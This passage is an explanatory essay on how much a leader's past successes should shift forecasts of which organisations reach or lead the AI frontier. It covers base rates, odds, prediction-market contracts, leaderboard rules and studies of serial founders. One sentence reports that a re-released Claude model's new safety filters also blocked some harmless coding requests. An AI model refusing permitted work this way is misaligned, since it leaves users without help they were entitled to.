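# How much a leader's past successes should count in forecasts of who will lead frontier AI

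## The question and the tools needed to answer it

AI forecasts often have to name organisations. Someone pricing shares in an AI company, or deciding which laboratories a safety law should cover, needs a probability that a particular organisation will reach the frontier, meaning the set of models at or near the best score on a named measure on a named date. Leading the frontier is a separate and harder event. Part of the evidence is who runs the organisation. Several of these leaders had built very large companies or run famous laboratories before they entered the current race, and forecasters tend to raise their estimates because of this. How much they should raise them is partly a matter of counting, which people seldom do.

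The habit has a slogan, "never bet against Elon", after Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman repeated a version of it in Fortune's *Bill Ackman, unfiltered* (2026). He said SpaceX is "a little farther behind on AI", but nobody builds infrastructure faster or more cheaply than Musk, and "I wouldn't bet against Elon." He disclosed that he holds SpaceX shares. Three months later Musk told his staff that the company was falling behind in AI, according to a New York Times story relayed in Ehsan's *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026). Ackman may turn out to be right, but his remark gives no probability or date, so it fits a 15% chance about as well as an 85% one, and nobody will be able to score it.

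### The leaders and their records

For forecasting, a person's record is everything they have run, including the failures, and how each turned out. Magazine profiles tend to leave out part of this record.

**Elon Musk** has the longest list of companies. He co-founded Zip2, a maker of online city guides that Compaq bought in 1999 for about $300 million. He then co-founded X.com, an online bank that merged in March 2000 with Peter Thiel's software company Confinity to form what became PayPal. He founded SpaceX in 2002 and has been Tesla's chief executive since 2008. Before 2023, he was involved in AI as a backer. He sat on OpenAI's original board, left in 2018, and invested early in DeepMind, as Pastis (2023) noted in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* when Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. That company is now SpaceXAI, the AI business of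 SpaceX, and makes the Grok models.

**Mark Zuckerberg** has run one company for his whole career. He co-founded Facebook at Harvard in 2004, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and renamed the firm Meta in 2021 to reflect a bet on virtual worlds that has since lost tens of billions of dollars. Meta has had an AI research laboratory since 2013, and by August 2026 Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described him and Elon Musk as gaining on the leading laboratories.

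Before he moved into AI, Sam Altman had a modest record as a founder and a much better one at picking other founders. His first company, the location-sharing service Loopt, sold for $43.4 million, according to Wikipedia's *Sam Altman*. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and became its chief executive in 2019. The board removed him in 2023 and took him back within days.

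Demis Hassabis worked on video games as a teenager and founded a games studio, Elixir, which closed in 2005 after seven years. He then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Under him, DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

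**Dario Amodei** had never run a company before he co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He holds a doctorate in biophysics, worked at Google Brain, and was vice president of research at OpenAI, where he led development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, reports that all seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020.

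Other researchers have made the same move. Ilya Sutskever, a Google machine-learning researcher before he helped found OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind and co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. None of the three had previously built a large company as chief executive.

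Even a short biography needs checking, because credit tends to go to the most famous person involved. Fortune (2014), in an article on Thiel, lists Musk as a co-founder of Tesla, a title he can legally use. But Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning incorporated the company in 2003, and Musk joined the following year as its main investor and chairman. His share of the credit for PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, is less clear. TheStreet's *Elon Musk Disagrees with Billionaire Peter Thiel on the Key to Success* recounts that the payment system came from Confinity. Musk became chief executive when Confinity merged with his company, but the board replaced him with Thiel about six months later. Musk has a far stronger claim to credit for SpaceX. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, names him as founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman,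 with about 82% of the votes, but Fortune (2026) attributes much of the daily running of the company to its president, Gwynne Shotwell.

The World Economic Forum's profile *Dario Amodei* has a similar slip. It calls him a co-creator of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, about two years after he left. His work on GPT-3 contributed to ChatGPT, so the credit has some basis, but a forecaster who recorded that he launched ChatGPT would be wrong.

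A leader's record must also exclude anything that happened after the day of the forecast. ChatGPT is fair evidence in a 2026 forecast of whether Altman's company will stay at the frontier, but it is not evidence that his record in 2019 pointed to success, because it is the success a 2019 forecaster would have been trying to predict.

These records also differ in kind. Musk and Zuckerberg had built companies, which markets value in money. Hassabis and Amodei had led laboratories and produced scientific results, and in Amodei's case the result was very close to the event in question, since GPT-3 was arguably the best language model in the world when it appeared. Altman had mostly chosen and advised people. Calling all five "proven" hides the fact that they have proved different things, and there is no common unit in which Tesla can be added to AlphaFold. (It's also awkward for the simplest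 version of the slogan that OpenAI and Anthropic, which set the pace for much of 2026, have the two chief executives with the least experience of building big companies. Two cases settle nothing, though.)

### Ability or luck

One intuition is that repeated success is the best available evidence of a founder's ability. Founders can't be given an exam, and they can easily charm interviewers, but building both a rocket company and a car company is hard to fake. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Fortune (2023) that Musk assembled great teams at Tesla and SpaceX, but that he also succeeded partly because "he just would not quit", an attitude Andreessen said spreads through a company. Investors evidently value Musk's record too. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) reports that it earns him respect on Wall Street, but counts his volatility as an added risk.

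If luck alone turned one start-up in a hundred into a giant, someone who founded two start-ups would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing both become giants. Ability therefore looks like a much better explanation when someone does succeed twice.

The opposing intuition rests on the same arithmetic but also depends on how many people were trying. If 50,000 people with no special ability each founded two companies, about five would still end up with two giants. Those five would be on the magazine covers, and the sayings would be about them. People would be discussing them because they succeeded, not because anyone had picked them at random.

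Sceptics can also point to SpaceX, whose first three launches failed before the fourth reached orbit in September 2008, when the company was almost out of money. If a valve had stuck that day, Musk would have been just as talented and stubborn, but there would be no slogan. Winners are also weak evidence for the value of stubbornness, because founders who refuse to quit and then fail don't get asked for their philosophy. The investor Elad Gil, quoted in the same Fortune article, warns that people can grind away for years on something that will not work. Failures within a successful record also tend to be forgotten. The blog post *Peter Thiel's moments of honesty* quotes an insider's account of a credit product at Musk's X.com that offered strangers limits of up to $10,000. About half of the lending went bad, compared with 4% to 6% at the worst subprime lenders, and the company withdrew the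 product.

Both sides can accept that founders differ in ability and that luck matters, but they disagree about how much each matters. The arithmetic above can't settle this because it assumes that ability plays no part. It would help to compare everyone who succeeded once and tried again with everyone else who tried. The previously successful should do much better the second time if talent explains most of their first success, and about as well as anyone with similar resources if luck explains most of it.

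Ackman himself claims that Musk builds infrastructure quickly and cheaply. Unlike the slogan "Don't bet against him", this describes a narrow skill that people can check. A forecaster can connect that skill to AI by asking how much of the race depends on data centres.

### From a record to a probability

To make a numerical forecast, a forecaster needs a starting point and a rule for adjusting it for the details of the case. The starting point is a base rate, which is how often the event has happened among comparable cases. Those cases are called the reference class. Choosing it takes judgement, since "every company that has trained a language model" will give a much lower rate than "every company that has spent a billion dollars on chips".

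Founders sometimes object, with some justification, that a truly new company has no comparable cases. But if nothing resembles SpaceXAI closely enough to count, then Tesla doesn't either, and forecasters can't use Musk's record or the base rate.

In an invented example, a hundred organisations have tried to reach the frontier and ten have got there, so the base rate is 10%. Some, but not all, of their leaders had a big success behind them.

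| | Reached the frontier | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with a big earlier success | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| Leader without one | 4 | 63 | 67 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more common a fact is among those who succeeded than among those who did not. An earlier success is present in 6 of the 10 organisations that reached the frontier (60%) and in 27 of the 90 that fell short (30%), which makes the likelihood ratio 2. The rule for updating is a multiplication:

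new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Doubling odds of 1 to 9 gives 2 to 9, or 2 chances out of 11, which is about 18%. In the table, 6 of the 33 organisations with such a leader reached the frontier, which is also about 18%.

Although leaders with past successes are twice as common among the winners, an organisation with such a leader is still more than four times as likely to fail as to succeed. The 27 organisations that had such leaders and failed matter as much to this result as the 6 that succeeded. Anyone who argues only that most organisations that reached the frontier had great leaders has used the left-hand column and ignored the failures in the column beside it.

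How much evidence changes a forecast depends on the starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 1% chance to about 2% and a 50% chance to 67%. So when people dispute whether Musk's record "matters a lot", they are often disagreeing about the base rate.

An odds ratio is different from a likelihood ratio, and confusing the two leads to wrong forecasts. An odds ratio divides the odds of success in one group by the odds in another. Here the odds are 6 to 27 for leaders with an earlier success and 4 to 63 for leaders without one, so the odds ratio is 3.5. A study that compares previously successful founders with first-time founders produces a figure of this type. A forecaster who multiplied the base-rate odds of 1 to 9 by 3.5 would get 28% instead of 18%. This is wrong because the 10% base rate already includes the organisations with previously successful leaders, whereas the odds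 ratio compares them only with the organisations that lack one. Multiplying by 3.5 is correct only if the starting odds are those of the group without an earlier success, 4 to 63, which gives 18%.

Two statistical effects distort the numbers that go into such a table. Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, because the extreme result was partly luck. Survivorship bias is the error of looking only at cases that succeeded or stayed visible, as happens when the 27 are missing.

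A forecaster first defines the event and counts how often it has happened, before thinking about any leader, because an impressive biography makes it hard to count honestly afterwards. The forecaster then looks at whether founders who succeeded once succeed again, and estimates how much of a leader's record is skill by moving the individual's results towards the group average. Separate corrections follow for selection and for the move from cars, rockets or social networks into AI. Only then does the forecaster consider money, staff and computing power, and only to the extent that they add something the leader's record has not already contributed. Finally, the forecaster checks the method against earlier forecasts about SpaceXAI, Meta and Anthropic, multiplies the odds through and commits to a probability.

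## Defining the event and counting how often it has happened

Counting how often organisations "reach the frontier" requires a measure, a date and a rule for how close to the top is close enough. Each choice changes the answer, sometimes by more than any fact about the leader could. In mid-2026, traders on one website gave Musk's AI company about a 2.5% chance of having the best AI model that year in one contract and about a 21% chance in another. These estimates were consistent because the contracts covered different events.

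### First on the day or first at some time

The website was Polymarket, a prediction market. People there buy shares that pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 21 cents implies a 21% chance.

The low figure comes from Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, which pays out on only one company, the owner of the top-ranked model at noon Eastern time on 31 December. In mid-June the odds were 2.5% for xAI (as the market still called SpaceXAI), 67% for Anthropic, 15% for Google and 11% for OpenAI. The high figure comes from Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, which pays out on every listed company that takes first place at any time before the year ends. In mid-May the odds were 21% for xAI, 77% for Google and 41% for OpenAI. Anthropic was not listed, probably because it was already first.

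A company that is first at noon on 31 December has also been first at some time, so the two chances are linked:

chance of being first on the day = chance of being first at some time × chance of being first on the day, given that it was first at some time

Taken at face value, the prices imply that if a Grok model took first place at some time during the year, it had about a 12% chance of being there on New Year's Eve (2.5% divided by 21%). The same calculation gives 19% for Google and 27% for OpenAI. In November 2025 Grok 4.1 took first place on the leaderboard that settles these contracts, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro displaced it about a day later. A lead that short would win a bet on "at some time" but lose a bet on almost any particular date.

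The 12% is rough, since the two prices are a month apart and both markets were tiny. People had traded $793 of xAI shares in the end-of-year contract and $3,158 in the any-time contract. The any-time contract also had Alibaba at 9% with no trading and Microsoft at 10% on $100 of trading. Shares seem to sit at nine or ten cents when almost nobody trades them, which may account for part of xAI's 21%. The low figure has better support. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?*, which republishes Polymarket's prices, had xAI at 3% on 29 July, after almost $30,000 of trading.

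Changing the date can matter as much as changing the type of contract. In December 2025, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, Polymarket traders gave Google a 65% chance of leading at the end of June 2026. By the second week of July, Anthropic's models held the top five places in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家. At the end of July, traders gave Google only a 12% chance of leading at the end of December. By mid-November Google was first again, and IT之家 reported that Gemini 4 Carbon had debuted at the top. A forecast made in July of who would lead "by the end of 2026" therefore started from very different standings than one made in November.

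### What Arena ranks

Both contracts resolve on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on the strength of 9.2 million votes. It turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* has released as open code. Bradley-Terry gives each model a score such that the gap between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, the formula is

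chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Gemini 4 Carbon led that day with 1,527 points, seven ahead of another Google model and 15 ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder. At those gaps, voters would pick the leader over the other Google model about 51 times in 100 and over Muse Wonder about 52 times. Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 22nd place, was 39 points behind the leader and would still beat it in about 44 comparisons out of 100. First place can settle a bet, but it is weak evidence of how much better the winner is.

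The margins are also often smaller than the measurement error. In the July ranking with five Anthropic models at the top, the leader had 1,505 points, give or take 8, and the runner-up had 1,504, give or take 4. Arena therefore publishes both a raw rank, which orders models by score and never contains a tie, and a rank spread, which gives the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold. Polymarket's contracts use the raw rank, so a company whose model is statistically level with the leader does not count as first. The any-time contract counts a tie for first place as a win, but that clause has little effect because the raw rank has no ties.

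The end-of-year contract breaks a tie in rank by the unrounded score and then by alphabetical order of company name, so if the unrounded scores also tied, xAI would lose to any listed company except Z.ai. It uses the ranking with "style control" switched off, so it doesn't correct for voters' preference for long, neatly formatted answers. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces the rules of a separate 2025 contract that differed mainly in having style control switched on, which was then Arena's default. Contracts with these two settings could resolve to different companies even if they checked Arena at the same time.

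Narrowing the subject has a similar effect. On 22 November, Google's lead over the next model was seven points overall but only one point on software questions.

### A new ruler in October 2026

Arena measures which answers people like. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines nine tests of what models get right, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. On 27 October 2026 the company moved from version 4.3 to version 5, removing three tests, adding two harder ones and upgrading three others. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now carry 60% of the weight, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, on purpose or by accident.

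Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, came next with 50. Four weeks later that model was second on Arena, where no OpenAI model made the top fifteen. In mid-October the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) had reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that Polymarket traders gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance of having the "best AI model" at the end of the month. The traders were probably right about Arena, but OpenAI finished October one point behind the leader on the other measure.

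The new version also widened the measured gap between the leaders and the best "open-weight" model, one that anyone can download and run, from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5. The old tests may have become too easy to separate strong models from very strong ones, and some models may have looked better than they were because they had seen public test questions during training. We can't tell from the new index how much each contributed. The gaps were widest on the new science tasks and on hard academic questions, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model 12 points behind the leaders, had the best score of any model on one of the two coding tests.

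The definition of "open" also needs to specify a date. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights but had not done so when the index came out. The best model that people could download that day scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

In mid-2026 the software company Doubleword drew a trend line through the shrinking delay between closed models and the open ones that matched them on this index. In Doubleword's *Prediction*, the line reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Five weeks before that date, the index changed and the closed models' lead widened. Forecasters who rely on an index should name the version and say what happens to the forecast if the publisher replaces it.

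In Version 5, the number of companies at the frontier also depends on the threshold. If reaching the frontier means having the top score, only Anthropic was there on 27 October. Counting companies within 3 points of the top adds OpenAI, and counting those within 8 points also adds Google. If it means having the best model on at least one of the nine tests, the number rises to five, because Moonshot and Meta each led one. SpaceXAI led none. A model's score also depends on how much is spent running it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much per task.

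### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public measures cover only models that people outside the company can use. Laboratories finish models weeks or months before releasing them, use them internally in the meantime, and sometimes never release them. The best model in the world on a given day may therefore not appear on any leaderboard.

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 but had to suspend it three days later because of US export controls, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). For almost three weeks the model existed but the public couldn't use it. It returned on 1 July with new safety filters, which also blocked some harmless coding requests. Some experts think its later score on LiveBench, a set of regularly rewritten test questions, came from the filtered version. If so, the score measured the released product and not everything the model could do.

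The same article covers a contract on Kalshi, another prediction market, about who will lead LiveBench's coding table on 31 December. Traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance. A panel of eight experts had a median forecast of 35% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI, and put a 9.5% chance on a company that Kalshi had not listed. If an unlisted company wins, all nine contracts become worthless. A market's rules determine which outcomes its prices can describe, and this market leaves out a win by an unlisted company with a hidden model.

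Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is an extreme case. At its launch he said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. If the plan worked, the company would go from having no product to leading the field in one step. Tracking only public releases therefore leaves a serious gap for a lawmaker who wants to know which laboratories have dangerous capabilities. The gap matters less for counting past events, since no one can count a hidden success, but it means that every rate below is a rate of reaching the *public* frontier.

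### Who counts as a contestant

A base rate needs a list of everyone who tried, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on who succeeded. This list includes every organisation that set out between 2015 and the end of 2023 to train general-purpose language models from scratch in competition with the leading ones, and that had raised, or could plainly spend, at least $100 million by the end of 2024. The 2023 cut-off gives each organisation about three years or more to succeed. It excludes Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, whose results are not yet known.

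Arena's overall text ranking is the best available measure of the outcome. It has run since May 2023, it covers nearly every AI developer, and the betting contracts use it. An organisation has *led* if one of its models has ever ranked first. It has *reached* the frontier if one of its models has been in the top ten at any time since the start of 2024, by which point the ranking included enough models for a top-ten place to be meaningful.

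The leader is the chief executive at entry, and the record is what that person had done by then. A "company" record means having built or run a business worth at least $1 billion. A "research" record means having a reputation for AI research, or for running an AI laboratory or team, without having built or run such a business. All other records are classed as "other".

| Start-up | Entry | Leader | Record before entry | Best place |
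|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman | Other: small start-up, Y Combinator | First |
| AI21 Labs | 2017 | Ori Goshen, Yoav Shoham | Research: Stanford professor (Shoham) | Lower |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Jonas Andrulis | Other: AI manager at Apple | Lower |
| Cohere | 2019 | Aidan Gomez | Research: co-wrote the Transformer paper | Top ten |
| Stability AI | 2019 | Emad Mostaque | Other: hedge funds | Lower |
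| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | Zhang Peng | Research: Tsinghua University laboratory | Top ten |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei | Research: GPT-2 and GPT-3 | First |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Noam Shazeer | Research: co-wrote the Transformer paper | Lower |
| Imbue | 2021 | Kanjun Qiu | Other: small start-up | Lower |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Yan Junjie | Research: SenseTime | Lower |
| Adept | 2022 | David Luan | Research: OpenAI, Google | Lower |
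| Inflection | 2022 | Mustafa Suleyman | Research: co-founded DeepMind | Lower |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee | Research: founded Microsoft's Beijing laboratory | Top ten |
| Baichuan | 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan | Company: Sogou, a search engine | Lower |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Company: High-Flyer, a hedge fund | Top ten |
| Light Years Beyond | 2023 | Wang Huiwen | Company: co-founded Meituan | No model |
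| Mistral | 2023 | Arthur Mensch | Research: DeepMind | Top ten |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Yang Zhilin | Research: language-model papers | Top ten |
| StepFun | 2023 | Jiang Daxin | Research: Microsoft | Top ten |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk | Company: Tesla, SpaceX | First |

(The Transformer, which a Google team published in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models.)

Several of these organisations gave up, and those are the ones people are most likely to leave out when making a list from memory. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. Amazon hired Luan and part of Adept's team that June. In August, Google rehired Shazeer, and Character.AI then stopped training large models of its own. Baichuan turned to medicine. 01.AI had a model ranked about sixth on Arena in October 2024, but within months it stopped training the very largest models. Wang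 Huiwen's start-up, Light Years Beyond, lasted a few months. Wang, who had helped build one of China's biggest delivery companies, withdrew because of ill health, and Meituan bought the start-up in June 2023, before it had released anything.

The large companies need a separate table because their leaders' records, such as Zuckerberg's at Meta, can't be distinguished from the companies' own. The entry years in it are approximate and mark each company's first large language model.

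| Large company | Entry | Leader | Record before entry | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2019 | Sundar Pichai | Manager of the same company | First |
| Nvidia | 2019 | Jensen Huang | Founder of the same company | Lower |
| Meta | 2020 | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder of the same company | Top ten |
| Microsoft | 2020 | Satya Nadella | Manager of the same company | Lower |
| Alibaba | 2021 | Daniel Zhang | Manager of the same company | Top ten |
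| Baidu | 2021 | Robin Li | Founder of the same company | Top ten |
| Huawei | 2021 | Ren Zhengfei | Founder of the same company | Lower |
| Amazon | 2022 | Andy Jassy | Manager of the same company | Lower |
| Tencent | 2022 | Pony Ma | Founder of the same company | Top ten |
| ByteDance | 2023 | Liang Rubo | Co-founder of the same company | Top ten |

This second list covers only the most visible efforts. Samsung, LG, JD.com, Xiaomi and others also trained language models. None of them has led, so adding them would lower the share that led.

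The "first" column is fairly safe. As far as the public record shows, four of the thirty organisations have held first place on the overall ranking: OpenAI from May 2023, Anthropic from March 2024, Google from August 2024 and xAI from February 2025, with Grok 3. Vicuna-13B topped the very first ranking, about a week before OpenAI's GPT-4 joined it, but LMSYS, the academic group that ran the site, had made that model by tuning Meta's LLaMA, so it doesn't count as trained from scratch. The "top ten" column is less certain, because Arena used to let statistically tied models share a rank, which gave many of them a higher place than they would get now. StepFun's place, around ninth in January 2025, is the most doubtful. Nvidia reached the top ten in 2024, but with a tuned version of Meta's Llama, which fails the "from scratch" condition. Meta took second place in April 2025 with an experimental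 version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Its third place in November 2026, with Muse Wonder, is a much better reason to count it.

### What the table gives as a base rate

| Group | Number | Led | Reached the top ten (including leaders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups, "company" record | 4 | 1 (25%) | 2 (50%) |
| Start-ups, "research" record | 12 | 1 (8%) | 7 (58%) |
| Start-ups, "other" record | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |
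| All start-ups | 20 | 3 (15%) | 10 (50%) |
| Large companies | 10 | 1 (10%) | 6 (60%) |
| Everyone | 30 | 4 (13%) | 16 (53%) |

About one organisation in eight has led and about half have reached the top ten, so the base rate differs by a factor of four depending on which event we forecast, even before we consider the leader's past successes. Someone who says that Musk was "always going to get there" and someone who says that he beat long odds may be talking about different events.

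Both are also rates for *ever* doing it, over three years or more, and the rates for a particular day are much lower. Only one of the thirty can be first on a given day, so their average chance is 1 in 30, or about 3%. On 22 November 2026, Google, Meta and Anthropic held the whole top ten, so the rate that day was 3 in 30, or 10%. Getting into the top ten is harder when one company fills six of its places, as Anthropic did that day. These averages are only a starting point, because organisations that have led before are more likely to lead again. If the lead always belongs to one of the four on the list that have held it, their average chance on a given day is 25%. Traders gave xAI a 2.5% or 3% chance of leading at the end of 2026, far below the average for former leaders and about the same as the average for all thirty.

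The count also helps check the prices in the any-time contract. Its fourteen prices add up to 250%, which is possible because several companies can win. But the prices of the eleven companies that had never led add up to 111%. Taken literally, this means traders expected about one new leader in the seven and a half months to the end of the year. Arena's ranking has had no new leader since xAI's arrival in February 2025. Some of that 111% surely comes from the prices that shares sit at when few people trade them. Anyone using such prices as a base rate for outsiders should cut them heavily.

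### How far to trust the split by record

These counts give little support to the slogan about Musk. The "company" group, made up of founders of billion-dollar businesses, led more often than the "research" group, 25% against 8%, but its only success in four attempts was Musk's own xAI. Without xAI, the group has led zero times in three attempts.

A 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that would not make the observed count very surprising, shows how little we can learn from four cases. For one success in four, it runs from under 1% to about 81%. For one in twelve, it runs from 0.2% to 38%. The "research" range lies almost entirely inside the "company" range, so the data don't show which kind of record is better for leading. For all twenty start-ups together, the range is 3% to 38%, which is wide but usable.

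The likelihood ratio from this table can be worked out in the same way as in the invented example earlier. A "company" record is present in 1 of the 3 start-ups that led (33%) and in 3 of the 17 that did not (18%), which gives a ratio of about 1.9. The trouble is that reasonable people would fill in the record column differently:

| Change to the coding | "Company" start-ups that led | Likelihood ratio |
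|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 1 of 4 | 1.9 |
| Treat OpenAI as having a "company" record | 2 of 5 | 3.8 |
| Treat High-Flyer as money managed, not a business worth $1 billion | 1 of 3 | 2.8 |
| Count co-founders of Inflection and AI21 Labs | 1 of 6 | 1.1 |

All of these changes are plausible. OpenAI launched in 2015 with Musk and Altman as co-chairs, and Altman was then running Y Combinator, whose start-ups were worth many billions. Inflection's co-founders included Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded LinkedIn. Amnon Shashua, the chairman of AI21 Labs, had built Mobileye, which Intel bought for about $15 billion. Depending on these decisions, a big business in the leader's past either nearly quadruples the odds or barely changes them.

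Hindsight makes this worse, because whoever codes the records knows how each company fared. In 2021 a neutral observer might well have ranked Shazeer above Amodei, but a coder today may be tempted to call Amodei's work on GPT-3 a strong record and Shazeer's work on the Transformer a background in research. Accounts of founders who failed also leave out parts of their biographies. Few accounts of AI21 Labs dwell on Mobileye, while most accounts of xAI mention Tesla. A fairer test would have someone code each record from documents dated before the company's first model, without knowing which companies went on to lead. People who follow AI already know how OpenAI fared, so they couldn't code its record this way, though they might manage it for Imbue.

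Using the table to forecast SpaceXAI is a problem because xAI is one of its cases. As with Altman and ChatGPT, the success that a forecaster is trying to predict can't also count as evidence for the record, so the ratio for Musk should leave xAI out. xAI's lead in 2025 is evidence about whether SpaceXAI will lead *again*, but it adds no evidence about the effect of having built a carmaker.

The overall rates are therefore useful for forecasting, at about 15% for a well-funded start-up ever leading and about 50% for one ever reaching the top ten. The differences between kinds of leader are not reliable enough to use, because the effect is probably modest and twenty start-ups are too few to measure it. Forecasters working now can't wait for more AI companies, but studies of founders in other industries have thousands of cases, and researchers coded those records before they cared who would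 win at AI.

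## Whether founders who succeeded once succeed again

### Founders who raised venture capital twice

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010), the most cited study on this question, covers companies that raised venture capital, which is money from investors who buy stakes in young firms and expect most of them to fail. It took 8,753 founders and their 3,796 companies from a commercial database, mostly from 1986 to 2000, and checked what had become of the companies by the end of 2007. It counted a company as a success if it had listed its shares on a stock market or filed papers to do so. A dot-com company that listed in 1999 and collapsed in 2001 therefore counts as a success, while a profitable company that stayed private counts as a failure. The results were similar when companies that sold for more than $50 million also counted as successes.

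Only 708 of the founders started another company that reached the database, and 36.7% of those, about 260 people, had succeeded with their first company. Although the study is large, its findings about previously successful founders are based on those 260 people.

Repeat founders differ from first-timers in ways other than ability. For example, a larger share of them work in California, and their later companies raise venture capital sooner, at an average age of 20 months against 37. Gompers and colleagues therefore used a model to estimate the chance of success from a founder's history, holding constant the industry, the year, the location, the company's age and stage, and its investors' experience. They ran it once treating each founder as one observation, and once treating each company as one.

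| Founder's history | Predicted success, by founder | Predicted success, by company |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier company succeeded | 30.3% | 30.7% |
| An earlier company failed | 21.8% | 21.3% |
| First company | 20.9% | 17.1% |

(The figures of 30%, 20% and 18% that often appear in articles about founders come from an earlier draft.)

By founder, the odds of success are 0.435 (30.3 to 69.7) after an earlier success and 0.264 (20.9 to 79.1) for a first-time founder, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.65. By company, the odds are 0.443 and 0.206, a ratio of about 2.15.

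The gap between these ratios is probably related to the size of founding teams. The founder column counts a company once for each of its founders. The company column counts it once, and treats it as having a past success if any of its founders had one. First-timers have a lower success rate when counted by company than by founder, which suggests that companies with many founders succeed more often than companies with one or two. Large teams are also more likely to include somebody with a past success, and the model doesn't adjust for team size. Part of the 2.15 ratio may therefore reflect larger teams, even though the company figure seems the right one for forecasting organisations.

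Both ratios are also imprecise. In the model, founders who had succeeded were 8.4 percentage points more likely to succeed than repeat founders who had failed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 14 points. That interval corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.2 to 2.0.

The distinction between an odds ratio and a likelihood ratio barely matters in this sample, because founders with a past success make up only about 4% of the cases. The odds for all founders together are therefore nearly the same as for first-time founders, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. The distinction matters more in AI, where four of the twenty start-ups listed above had a leader with a "company" record.

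Founders who had failed before succeeded about as often as first-time founders (21.8% against 20.9%). Counted by company, the founders who had failed had a modest lead, though team size may again explain some of it. *Do serial entrepreneurs run successively better-performing businesses?* (Parker, 2013) describes a theory in which founders learn from bad ventures and grow overconfident after good ones, so they do better after a failure than after a success, but Gompers and colleagues found that founders did better after a success than after a failure.

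Gompers and colleagues caution that investors seldom back the worst failures a second time, so the founders who failed and came back are probably the better ones among those who failed. They also suspect that the very best founders never start a second company because they are too rich or too busy with the first. Mark Zuckerberg fits this description. If they are right, the true advantage of past success is larger than the table suggests.

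Perhaps past winners do better because investors know things about them that no database records, and back only those who deserved their success. Gompers and colleagues tested this in two ways. They found that past winners still had an advantage when they started again within three years, before anyone could learn much about them. They also found that past winners did no better when an investor from their earlier company backed the new one than when their investors were new to them.

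Experienced investors helped founders, except those who had already succeeded. Counted by company, first-time founders succeeded 20.9% of the time with an experienced venture capital firm and 14.3% of the time with an inexperienced one. For founders with a past success, the rates were 32.2% and 31.6% respectively. A forecaster who has already raised an estimate for the founder's record should therefore be slow to raise it again because a famous fund has invested. After adjusting for age, stage and industry, Gompers and colleagues found that investors didn't pay higher valuations for companies whose founders had succeeded before.

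### Good timing or good management

Of the computer start-ups founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with only 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who took a 1985 start-up public had therefore outdone most of their peers, while those who did so with a 1983 start-up had a good deal of help from timing.

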